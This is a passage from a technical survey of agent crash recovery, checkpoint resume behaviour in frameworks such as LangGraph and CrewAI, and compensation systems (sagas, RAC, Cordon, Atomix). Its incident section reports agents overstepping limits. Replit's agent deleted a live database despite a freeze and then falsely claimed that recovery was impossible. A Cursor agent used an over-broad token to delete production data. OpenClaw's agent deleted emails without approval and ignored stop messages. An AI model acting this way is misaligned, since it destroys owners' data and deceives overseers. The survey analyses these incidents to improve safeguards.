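- If the purpose has changed, it blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier one and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.
- If the call would reuse a spent approval or credential, it tells the agent before the call goes out.

This design allows for a rewind in which the user does want to pay someone else. However, Zheng and colleagues demonstrated only the problem and did not implement ACRFence, so nobody has measured how often its comparisons would be right. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify calls and that an attacker could fool it. For example, the model might mistake a second genuine $740 invoice from Harlow Ltd for a repeat and leave it unpaid.

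ACRFence would also have to write its log in the same order as the payment protocol. If it wrote an entry only after a call, a crash between the call and the entry could lose the record of the payment. If it wrote the entry first and crashed before the reply, it would have no saved response to return and would need to resend the request with the original key.

Using a language model for the comparison saves developers from labelling the important fields of every tool. For payments, though, labelling takes little work, and ordinary code can then compare the invoice number, amount and recipient exactly. That would be more reliable than asking another model whether two payments mean the same thing.

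## What agent frameworks do when a run resumes

Developers usually rely on their agent framework to handle recovery, so whether the invoice agent repeats a payment after a crash depends partly on how the framework treats finished steps. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that no two behaved the same way.

### Pausing for approval and resuming

In LangGraph, a developer attaches a checkpointer, the component that saves snapshots, and gives each run a thread ID. A step that needs a person's decision calls the "interrupt" function with a question, such as "Pay $740 to Harlow Ltd?". LangGraph saves the run and waits as long as necessary. When the person answers, the developer's program starts the graph again with the same thread ID and passes in the answer, which becomes the result of the interrupt call.

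LangChain explains that when a paused LangGraph run resumes, it repeats the whole interrupted step from the beginning instead of continuing from the line where it paused. If the step emails a supplier before asking a manager for approval, the supplier gets a second email when the manager answers. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the interrupt that pauses the step, move them to a separate step or make them safe to repeat. It also advises checking prices and policies again after a long pause.

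The frameworks' documentation differs on whether finished work can run again. CrewAI originally told developers that a crew (a group of agents), a flow (a program made of methods) or a single agent could "resume without re-running completed work". Its current documentation makes the narrower claim that "Completed tasks are skipped". LangChain promises that if one step in a superstep fails, LangGraph doesn't rerun the ones that succeeded. It also promises that LangGraph will reuse the saved result of an action if the developer has wrapped that action in a construct called a task. LlamaIndex promises less in *Writing durable workflows*: "Resume is at-least-once". Finished steps don't run again, but a step that was running when the snapshot was taken restarts from the beginning.

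Khan calls these promises incompatible, which seems slightly too strong, since LangChain also warns that a paused step starts over. But a developer who moves the invoice agent to another framework gets no error or warning if a payment that used to happen once can now happen twice.

### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan defines six properties that a framework should have. The examples are for the invoice agent.

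| Property | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- |
| Continue from the saved point | After a crash, the agent starts again with an empty ledger total |
| Perform each effect at most once | The agent pays invoice 17, crashes and pays it again |
| Let different answers lead to different branches | The manager rewinds and answers "no", but the agent acts on the earlier "yes" |
| Refuse invalid saved state | The framework saves an invoice with no amount, although the format requires one |
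| Use each approval once | The manager's single "yes" arrives twice, and the agent pays twice |
| Decide recovery from durable data alone | Two recoveries from identical records differ on whether to repeat a payment |

The limit on effects applies within one branch. If a user deliberately starts a second branch from an old checkpoint, each branch may perform the effect once.

A second "yes" for invoice 17 might be an accidental duplicate, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly if the two messages are identical. Any fixed response is wrong in one case, and a random choice is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The caller therefore needs a way to mark a request as a new branch.

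A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six properties. Khan therefore adds a requirement that an interrupted run can eventually finish.

### Results for the five frameworks

Khan's main tests used short Python programs instead of a language model, so the results didn't depend on a model's choices. Each program counted its effects. In tests with a database, a file outside the framework also recorded them, which could reveal repeated effects missing from the framework's own records.

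| Property | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | CrewAI | pydantic-graph | AutoGen AgentChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version tested | 1.2.9 | 2.22.2 | 1.15.2 | 1.107.1 | 0.7.5 |
| Continue from saved point | Yes, after a pause | In one of two patterns | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Each effect at most once | After a pause, not after a crash | In one of two patterns | No | Yes | Yes |
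| Different answers, different branches | No | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Refuse invalid state | No | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Use each approval once | Only if answers arrive one at a time | Yes | Not tested | Yes | No approval step |
| Recovery from durable data | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The passes apply only to the situations Khan tested. For example, Khan tested simultaneous answers to one approval in LangGraph, but the other passes for approvals involve one answer at a time.

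When Khan killed the process while a run was waiting for an answer, all three frameworks that support such a pause resumed without repeating anything. LangGraph's two saves at the end of a step can reach storage in either order, but recovery made the same decision in both cases.

### LangGraph: repeated work, ignored answers and invalid state

To test crash recovery, Khan let a LangGraph task finish, waited until its result was in the database, then killed the process and resumed the run in a new one. LangGraph ran the finished task again, and the external record showed two effects instead of one.

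The timing of the kill made little difference. Khan killed a two-task run after each of its five saves in turn, and finished work ran again in all four cases where the run was incomplete. LangGraph did keep the result of a finished parallel step when another step raised an error and the same process retried. The promise not to rerun successful steps therefore held after an ordinary error but not after the process was killed.

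LangGraph also ignored changed answers. Khan answered a paused step with "true", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "false". The second run still used "true", because LangGraph saved the new answer but gave priority to the one already recorded for that step. This fault is a side effect of a useful design choice, since the same rule makes it harmless to send an identical answer twice.

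This happened in all five releases that Khan checked, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. LangChain's changelog for version 1.1.0, from March 2026, describes a fix for replays that reused old answers, but it evidently didn't cover this case. The advice in a LangChain forum thread, *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, is to label the new answer with the question's ID. That advice was for the JavaScript version, and the same method failed in Khan's Python tests.

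Khan repeated the test with agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they used the old answer in all 80 runs. In an earlier trial, a person's edited decision had no effect, and the tool ran a second time with the original value. If a manager rewinds the invoice agent to reject a payment, the agent could make the payment again.

To test how LangGraph handles invalid state, Khan used a field that could contain only a list of strings and had a step add an empty value. LangGraph saved it without an error. If that was the run's last step, nothing signalled the problem, even when a new process loaded the data. If more steps followed, an error appeared one superstep later, after LangGraph had saved the invalid checkpoint. LangGraph's functions for reading that run's state then failed too.

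### CrewAI: a repeated effect with a correct total

In Khan's CrewAI test, the second method of a flow failed after the first had finished and CrewAI had saved a checkpoint. After the restore, CrewAI ran the first method again, so its effect happened twice. The flow's total was still correct at 11, because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the starting values. If the first method charged a customer's card, the customer would pay twice while the flow's records looked normal.

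CrewAI has another saving feature, called "persist", which restored the saved total before running the first method again. That flow finished with a total of 12. The feature's documentation doesn't specify whether finished methods run again, so Khan reports the repeat without saying that it contradicts the documentation.

These results cover only flows. Khan hadn't yet tested crews, which needed live agents, so *Safe to Resume?* may be correct for crews when it says that CrewAI skips completed tasks.

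A restored crew can also lack some of its safety checks. CrewAI rebuilds the crew from the checkpoint file, which doesn't include guardrails (checks on a task's output) written as Python functions, so those guardrails don't run after a restore. CrewAI warns about them when it writes the checkpoint. The invoice agent, for example, could lose a function that rejects unapproved payments above $500.

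### LlamaIndex, pydantic-graph and AutoGen

LlamaIndex performed well when one step asked the question and another received the answer. The first step didn't run again, and two restores with different answers produced different results. When a single step instead waits for the answer partway through, the code before the wait runs again. LlamaIndex warns developers about this, so Khan classifies it as a documented difference.

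In pydantic-graph, a crash in the middle of a step made the run impossible to resume, because the library would not load the file it had saved. No action was repeated, but the invoice agent would never finish its payments. A kill between two steps caused no problem, but agents spend much of their time inside long steps, so a crash is likely to happen during one. Version 2 of the library removes this way of saving runs.

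AutoGen leaves storage to the developer. It rejected saved state that Khan had tampered with, and loading the same state twice added no effects.

Khan also ran the basic scenarios on DBOS, a durable execution engine like those in the previous section, and it passed all of them. It took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer. That delay would be worth accepting to prevent a repeated payment, but developers would have to adopt the engine's way of running programs. LlamaIndex already offers DBOS as an option for running its workflows.

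### Several processes resuming one approval

Suppose two servers both receive the manager's approval for invoice 17. If the second approval arrives after the run has finished, LangGraph correctly ignores it. Khan tested what happens when both arrive at the same time, using separate processes that shared one database.

With two processes, the effect happened twice in each of the ten trials, on both SQLite and PostgreSQL. If the processes had different answers, LangGraph acted on both. The final saved state recorded only one branch, so it showed a single payment.

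Khan then varied the number of processes from 2 to 16 and spread their arrivals over up to 25 milliseconds. This gave 40 settings across the two databases, with ten trials each. In 36 of the 40 settings, every process performed the effect in every trial. The effect happened 2,628 times across all 400 trials, instead of 400 times. When 16 processes started together, one approval produced 16 effects every time.

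Both resumes pass the check because LangGraph doesn't check and use up an approval in a single operation. It reads the checkpoint, finds the approval waiting and runs the payment step. The approval doesn't reliably count as used until that step ends, so a second process that reads the checkpoint during the payment also finds it waiting. This is a lost update, like the overwritten memory files described earlier. The database's locks don't prevent it, because nothing makes the second process confirm that the approval is still unused before it pays.

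The risk therefore lasts as long as the step. Khan tested this with four processes, varying the length of the step and the spread of arrival times. The table gives the average share of processes that performed the effect on SQLite. The correct result is 25%, or one process out of four.

| Length of the step | Arrive together | Spread over 100 ms | Spread over 500 ms | Spread over 1 s | Spread over 3 s |
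| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added delay | 100% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 500 ms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

If the payment step also waits 30 seconds for a model's reply, a duplicate approval that arrives during that wait could cause a second payment. An idempotency key saved before the pause would let the payment service reject the second payment, but not every service accepts these keys.

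A separate test on LangChain's forum found a related fault (bharatnpti, 2026, *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL*). The test paused one LangGraph process during a model call, let a second process finish the run, and then resumed the first. The first process's checkpoint became the latest one, and the second's final checkpoint was no longer reachable. The saved run no longer matched the answer the second process had already given its user, and neither process reported an error.

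### Claiming the approval before any step runs

Khan built a repair called REMIT, which sits between LangGraph and its database. The first version tried to claim the approval when LangGraph saved the answer. This failed because LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the step is running, so REMIT rejected the slower process only after it had performed the effect.

The working version makes the claim earlier:

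1. Each process loads the latest checkpoint, as LangGraph always does before running a step.
2. If an approval is waiting, REMIT adds a row for that run and checkpoint to the shared database, which accepts only one such row.
3. The process that adds the row continues. Any other process gets an error before it runs a step.

With this protection on, the effect happened exactly once in all ten trials on each database. The protection also worked in all ten trials with processes on two machines, where unmodified LangGraph performed the effect twice each time.

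REMIT leaves this protection off by default because LangGraph uses the same operation to inspect a paused run and to resume one. With the protection on, a monitoring page that checked whether invoice 17 was still waiting would claim the approval and block the real payment. Developers who turn it on have to mark such inspections.

A claim also only determines which process may act. If that process dies during the payment, the harness still has to check whether the payment went through.

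REMIT fixes ignored answers in a similar way. When a user explicitly chooses a checkpoint to resume from, REMIT hides the old answer so that LangGraph uses the new one. REMIT can also check state before LangGraph saves it and reject invalid data with an error. Khan doesn't report a matching fix for the work LangGraph repeats after a process dies.

### What Khan proved and what Khan measured

The proofs concern a simplified model of a run, in which tasks happen in order and one needs approval. A program checked all 7.4 million states of a version with ten tasks and up to four crashes, and none broke the six properties. A further proof covers runs of any length. These results show that a single system can satisfy all six properties, but not that any real framework does. Khan also proved parts of REMIT correct, including the function that decides what to rerun, but no proof covers the whole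 package.

The findings about frameworks come from tests of specific versions. The tests covered killed processes but not power cuts. Khan doesn't estimate how often these faults occur in practice, and doesn't claim that the six properties are complete or that the five frameworks are representative.

Khan worked alone, and the repository with the tests was still private when the paper appeared in August 2026, although developers could install REMIT. Khan also discloses that one results file, supposedly from a second machine, was a copy of the first machine's file with the name changed. Khan added a check to catch such copies. Independent confirmation would therefore be valuable, and other developers had already provided some by reporting the ignored answers, the invalid state and CrewAI's repeated methods. The forum test also supports the finding that LangGraph doesn't protect a run from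 two simultaneous processes.

### Changes since the tests

Khan tested a LangGraph version from 10 July 2026. According to LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), 15 more releases had followed by 20 November. Since September, developers have been able to define a format for a person's answer and have LangGraph reject answers that don't match it. This check wouldn't catch invalid data that a step adds elsewhere in the state.

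Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a new strict mode in version 1.2.20, from 5 November, that refuses out-of-date answers to an interrupt. This should help with late duplicates. It would stop simultaneous duplicates only if LangGraph also marks the approval as taken before running the step, which the notes don't mention. The November notes also list no fix for invalid state or for work repeated after a process is killed. Developers on newer versions would have to rerun the tests to find out which faults remain.

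In November, LangChain still promised that LangGraph wouldn't rerun successful steps. Its guidance on interrupts, like LlamaIndex's, makes developers responsible for actions that a rerun could repeat. On the forum, bharatnpti pointed out that LangChain's test suite for checkpointers never uses two writers, and proposed an optional test for checkpointers described as controlling who may write. Someone replied that the problem was "a real gap", supported the idea and asked for a formal issue, but it isn't clear whether they speak for LangChain.

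## What reported incidents show

Suppose the invoice agent empties the company's reserve account. If a summary had dropped the line "Don't touch the reserve account", that would be a state failure, and better handling of the agent's memory could have prevented it. If the line was in the model's context and the agent moved the money anyway, with a login that allowed it, the fault lies in the agent's permissions and judgment, and better memory would not have helped.

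Only two of the four best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 look like state failures, meaning that the agent would not have done the damage if it had had complete and current information.

| Incident | Damage | Recovered | Main cause | Evidence for the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | A user's project files | No recovery reported | State: the agent relied on a folder that apparently didn't exist | Good for the false belief, weak for how the files vanished |
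| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Hundreds of emails trashed or archived | Unclear | Probably state: compaction dropped an instruction | Moderate |
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database of executives and companies | Yes | Permissions and judgment | Good for permissions, weak for the agent's reasons |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database for car rental firms | Apparently in full | Permissions and judgment | Good |

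Nobody has reported that a crash or a restore came before any of them.

### A failed command taken as a success

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, asked it to rename its current folder and move the files to a new one. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the sequence:

1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
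2. It ran commands to move the files into that folder.
3. It listed the original folder, saw no files there and declared this stage of the work complete.

The original folder would look empty whether the files had been moved or lost, so the check in step 3 couldn't show which had happened. Listing the destination would have exposed the problem. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed.

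It is less clear how the files disappeared. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), a reprinted news report, gives Gupta's explanation, which is that the Windows move command renames a file if the destination folder doesn't exist. The first file would take the missing folder's name, and each later file would overwrite the one before, leaving only the last.

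Programmers disputed Gupta's analysis in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another that it creates the missing folder. A third wrote that overwriting would still leave one file behind, and that the output Gupta published didn't show one. Gupta had said that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

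The agent very probably built on a failed command, since it behaved as if the missing folder existed. The public accounts don't establish whether the model overlooked an error message or never received one. The developers would need to make the model check its results in the first case and fix the tool in the second.

### An instruction probably lost in a summary

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had tested OpenClaw on a small inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent then trashed and archived hundreds of emails without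 showing her a plan.

The explanation is plausible because compaction has had the same effect in controlled experiments, including one with a similar email task. But Yue wasn't certain of it herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. A leftover instruction would also be a state failure, but fixing it would mean removing outdated text from the agent's files, and pinning the newer instruction might not be enough. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue and doesn't present it as established.

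If the summary still contained the instruction to wait, compaction didn't lose it. If the instruction was missing, the case for Yue's explanation would be much stronger, although a leftover "be proactive" instruction could still have contributed.

Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. She sent three messages telling it to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it was already running commands, and finally had to shut it down from the computer that hosted it. An earlier summary couldn't have dropped messages she hadn't yet sent. The harness may have held the messages until the current commands finished, in which case the model hadn't received them. Or the model may have received them and continued anyway, which would be a failure of judgment.

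### Two deletions that better memory would not have prevented

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran some database queries that returned nothing, then ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

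Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent therefore had direct access to live data during ordinary development, and the freeze existed only as text that the model could disregard. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of testing and live databases. That change would protect the live data whether or not the agent remembered the freeze.

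A state failure may still have contributed. The agent could have treated the database as already empty because its queries returned no results, and compaction could have removed the warnings from such a long conversation. No public evidence supports either possibility. The claim that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent itself.

The PocketOS case has better evidence because the hosting company, Railway, published its own account. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When the agent found that a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume that held the live database.

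Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains how Railway's systems let an agent delete a volume. The agent found an access token saved on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project and environment. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

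Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent as saying afterwards that it had "guessed instead of verifying". If so, the agent was wrong about what the volume contained because it had never checked, not because a record it relied on had been lost or gone out of date. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the agent believed.

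### Backups that still existed

In both database incidents, the owner received false information about whether the data could be recovered.

Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback included database changes. SaaStr attributes the false statement to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. If so, the agent would have made up an answer because it never had the information, not because it had lost something it had stored. Replit later gave the agent access to the documentation.

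PocketOS founder Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an AI agent had deleted the company's database and all volume-level backups. Crane believed that three months of reservations were gone, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Computing reported that Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both.

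Railway's account differs from Crane's. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups in a way that made them "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Tom's Hardware reports that the company had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it used. Crane's description was reasonable given what the interface showed, but the data still existed. The incident resembles the crashes after which coding tools showed an empty list of sessions although the session files were intact.

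A false report that backups are gone can cause a second loss, for example if the owner rebuilds the system over storage that was still recoverable. After a destructive action, it is safer to stop all writes, try a restore into a separate location and ask the host what copies it holds than to rely on the agent's word about whether the data can be recovered.

According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the development and live databases now have separate recovery methods. A checkpoint rollback restores the development database, while a separate restore returns the live one to a chosen point in time. This protects live data from a developer's rollback, but anyone who needs to restore both has to choose matching times.

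### Agents explaining their own mistakes

News reports prominently quoted confessions from all three coding agents. Gemini CLI described its "gross incompetence", Replit's agent described a "catastrophic failure on my part", and Cursor's agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given.

These statements are weak evidence of cause. When a user asks a model why it deleted something, the model has only the conversation from which to construct a plausible answer. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion suggested demonstrating this by inventing a conversation in which the model did something odd, then asking it why. The model will give reasons for an action it never took. The wording of the question also affects the answer, and an angry user who demands an explanation is likely to get an admission of guilt.

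An agent's confession can also mislead people about what was in its memory when it acted. Replit's agent evidently had the freeze instruction available when it admitted violating the freeze, perhaps because Lemkin had just repeated it. That doesn't establish that the instruction was in its context when it ran the deletion.

Another commenter defended asking the model for an explanation, because it can read parts of the context that some tools hide from users and can search a long log faster than a person. This is a fair use of the model, since an investigator can check any command that it says returned an error. Gemini CLI's explanation also pointed to a command, the folder command, but wrote only that it "likely failed silently", which is a hypothesis rather than something read in the log.

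### Why crash faults rarely appear in public

Four incidents are too few to estimate how often any kind of failure happens. They became known because the damage was obvious, the owner wrote about it and the agent's apology was quotable. A fault caused by a crash usually has none of these features.

Memory failures can be hard to recognize, and companies have little reason to publish the small accounting errors they cause. If an agent pays a $740 invoice twice, the second payment looks like an ordinary billing mistake, because each payment has a valid approval and the agent's records may list only one. If a crash erases the rule that the agent must ask before paying more than $500, the agent starts paying larger invoices without asking, and the company may not notice for months. Even someone who does notice has to connect the payment with a restart that may have happened days earlier.

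A crash can also destroy evidence of what happened just before it, because the last log entries are the most likely to be lost with the page cache. A restore can remove more evidence. According to the Replit guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverts the agent's conversation, so recovering the data could erase the agent's copy of the events that led to the rollback.

Developers' bug trackers contain reports of corrupted memory files and repeated tool calls, which suggests that the lack of well-known crash incidents is partly due to under-reporting. Serious incidents may also be rare, because crashes in the short gap between an action and its record are uncommon and many agents still do work that someone can repeat without harm. Incidents are probably under-reported, but the extent is unknown.

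Outsiders sometimes can't tell which kind of failure occurred. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, described a December outage at Amazon Web Services that occurred after engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes. Amazon called it a "user error". That could mean someone gave the tool too much access, but it is unclear from that description whether the tool was also working from outdated information.

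### Logs that could establish a crash fault

If the company finds that its agent paid invoice 17 twice, a crash is only one of several possible explanations, and each would leave different records.

| Possible cause | What the records would contain |
| --- | --- |
| A crash before the agent saved the receipt | The process ended between the two requests, and the context after the restart has no receipt |
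| A user rewound the agent | A restore command, with a checkpoint older than the first payment |
| Two processes used one approval | Two processes running at once, both with the same approval number |
| The model overlooked the receipt | The receipt is in the context that the model received before the second request |
| The network delivered one request twice | The harness sent one request, but the payment service received two |

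To tell these apart, an investigator needs the exact text the model received before each payment, including any summary. The ordinary conversation log may not be enough, because it can contain messages that compaction had already removed from the model's context. A hash of the text would prove that two calls received the same input, but it couldn't reveal a missing sentence. Storing the full text uses more space and may expose confidential data, so the company would have to restrict access to it.

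The harness should also log every tool call with its arguments, raw result and any error code. In the Gemini CLI case, the raw result of the folder command would show whether the model ignored an error. For memory, the log should include the version the agent read, the version it wrote and whether the flush succeeded. For restarts, it should include when each process started and stopped, which checkpoint it loaded and which parts of the agent's state came from elsewhere.

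Vanlightly recommends logging each operation before performing it, partly so that people can reconstruct events when they have to repair damage by hand. Each entry also needs an identifier that the payment service records, such as an idempotency key, because the two systems' clocks may differ by more than the time between events.

These logs have to be stored where neither a restore nor the agent can change them. Anyone investigating an agent that lacks such logs should copy its conversation, memory files and checkpoints before trying a rollback.

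## Undoing or delaying external actions

Logs can show that the invoice agent paid the wrong supplier, but a restore won't bring the money back. A harness can compensate with a new action that offsets the old one, such as requesting a refund. Alternatively, it can hold the payment until the whole task has passed its checks.

### Sagas: a planned reversal for each step

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a form of compensation called a saga, for jobs that run too long to fit in one database transaction. A saga splits the job into steps that commit separately and pairs each step with an action that reverses it. In the notation of Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, step Tᵢ has the reversal Cᵢ. If step j fails, the full sequence of actions is

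T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the invoice agent buys a desk from Harlow Ltd in three steps, and the last one fails.

| Action | Result |
| --- | --- |
| T₁: order the desk | Harlow confirms the order |
| T₂: pay $740 | The payment service returns a reference number |
| T₃: book a van to collect the desk | Fails because no van is available |
| C₂: request a refund, using the reference number | The $740 comes back |
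| C₁: cancel the order | Harlow closes the order |

The agent undoes the steps from last to first because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the order first, Harlow might have no open order to refund.

The harness needs the payment's reference number to request the refund, so it must save each reply where a restore can't remove it. A refund is also an external action, so it needs its own saved request and idempotency key.

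Reversals can also fail. If each refund independently succeeds 98% of the time, an agent trying to reverse ten payments will fail to recover at least one about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

### Why a refund doesn't recreate the earlier state

Compensation does not always return a system to its original state, although Chang and Geng describe it that way. Their own travel example includes airline cancellation fees. Even a full refund may not undo everything, because other people and programs can act between the payment and the refund.

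Suppose the company's account holds $1,000 when the agent pays $740 for the desk. The next day, the electricity company tries to collect $300, finds only $260 and records a missed payment. The refund then brings the balance back to $1,000, but the electricity bill is still unpaid. If the agent had never paid for the desk, the account would hold $700 and the bill would be settled.

In symbols, let S be the state before the payment T, let U be what others do before the refund, and let C be the refund. A perfect reversal would require

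C(U(T(S))) = U(S)

This holds when nobody else's actions depend on the payment. The harness can't guarantee that, because others can see each step of a saga as soon as it commits.

### Who chooses the reversal: SagaLLM and RAC

In SagaLLM, a language model plans the task and, after a person approves the plan, writes the code to carry it out. The model also chooses the tool that reverses each step and the inputs for that tool. If a step fails, the code runs the reversals from last to first, and the model makes a new plan.

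Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give more of this work to fixed code. RAC logs each tool call before running it. When a call fails, it does the following:

1. It retries the call if the error looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it reverses every completed call, starting with the latest.
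4. It adds a report of the failure and the reversals to the agent's context.

Fixed code therefore determines when to reverse actions and in what order. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. RAC asks a model to choose the reversing tool only if developers haven't specified one.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC and SagaLLM on five planning problems whose prompts described the possible failures. RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per problem and took 14 to 32 seconds, while SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens and took 106 to 646 seconds. Both solved nearly every problem, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether RAC solved one of them in all three runs or in only one. SagaLLM performed many unnecessary reversals, averaging 137 on a problem about planning a family dinner.

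The researchers then added three problems with failures that the prompts didn't mention.

| Problem | Solved by SagaLLM | Solved by RAC | SagaLLM's tokens and time | RAC's tokens and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines fail temporarily | 1 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 71,000; 532 s | 9,000; 18 s |
| Machines fail permanently | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 80,000; 202 s | 76,000; 58 s |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95,000; 173 s | 189,000; 74 s |

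RAC was faster on all three problems, but it used twice as many tokens on the flight problem, the one most like reversing payments. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.4, neither system solved the flight problem in any of three runs, though three runs are too few to establish a success rate. The comparison may also be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code didn't run and RAC's developers had to repair it.

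The results mainly compare a model that replans after each failure with a fixed recovery procedure. They don't show whether a model is worse at choosing reversals, because in most of these tests RAC also used a model to choose them. A version of RAC with reversals specified by hand solved both machine problems just as often.

Developers should still specify the reversals for payments. If RAC finds no reversal for a tool, it treats the tool as changing nothing. This keeps harmless tools usable, but if RAC failed to find the refund tool, it would not refund the payment during a rollback.

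### Cordon: checking the whole task before anything leaves

The other approach is to keep external actions waiting. In Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, a task's file changes go into a separate copy of the workspace, and its messages and payments go into an outbox. The commit rule for a task T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon lets a task commit only if it satisfies the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. The task's external effects must all still be in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to undo the task's file writes and deletions. If the task doesn't meet these conditions, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels the waiting effects.

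Checking the whole task can reveal problems that are not visible in any single step. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they could leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results were used to produce each later one, so it can trace the message back to the log.

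Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 before commit and detected 5 afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the checks work but not how many other harmful actions would get through.

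In a separate rollback test, the agent made a damaging change to its workspace, then tried to continue after the change was undone. It succeeded in all 15 trials with Cordon and in 12 with Git's most thorough cleanup. Cordon's median rollback time was 4.17 milliseconds. All these changes were local, so the test doesn't show how well Cordon recovers from a crash while releasing a payment.

The main drawback was the wait for approval. When every request was approved, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, or 22.7% longer. Without the approval wait, tasks were faster than with the unprotected agent, partly because Cordon ended some harmful runs early. Token use fell by 24 to 28% across Cordon's approval settings.

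Holding a payment in an outbox only postpones the gap between making it and recording it until the payment is released. If Cordon crashes during that gap, it resends the payment only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it marks the payment for review or compensation.

### Atomix: waiting for earlier work to finish

A task can pass its own checks and still conflict with another task, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for the order in which tasks commit.

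Atomix gives transactions increasing numbers. Each resource, such as Harlow Ltd's supplier record, has a number called a frontier. The harness raises the frontier to e only after every transaction with a number below e that touches the resource has finished. Before a transaction can commit, the harness seals it, so the agent can't add more reads or actions. A sealed transaction T with number e(T) can commit when

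frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

Suppose transaction 11 corrects Harlow's bank account number while transaction 12 prepares to pay Harlow. Atomix holds the payment until transaction 11 finishes. It then detects that transaction 12 read the old account number, cancels transaction 12 and reruns it with the new number.

Atomix immediately runs actions that it can reverse, and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until commit. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which the transaction should fail without sending its email.

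| Method | Emails wrongly sent |
| --- | --- |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Two other methods that hold the email until commit | 0 each |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Compensation with a saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classed | 300 |

In 500 matching cases where the email should have gone out, every method sent it. Compensation did badly because a sent email can't be recalled. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on the developer labelling each tool correctly.

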